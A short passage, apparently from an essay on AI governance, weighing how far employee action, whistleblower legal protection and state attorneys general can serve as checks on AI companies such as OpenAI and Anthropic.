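Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated the three employees fairly, but their colleagues will have noticed the risk, and journalists need employees who are willing to talk. The staff who brought Altman back in 2023 were safe because almost all of them acted together, whereas OpenAI can manage without three people. Unless many others are ready to join them, employees who object need the legal protection that Toner asked the Senate for in 2024, so Wiblin's faster method relies partly on the slower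 one.

The campaign over OpenAI's charter avoided this problem because it did not depend on the staff. Its supporters appealed to two state attorneys general, who could take the company to court. Wiblin's suggested fix to Anthropic's bill would also rely on state attorneys general, by letting them ask a federal judge to stop a dangerous model.
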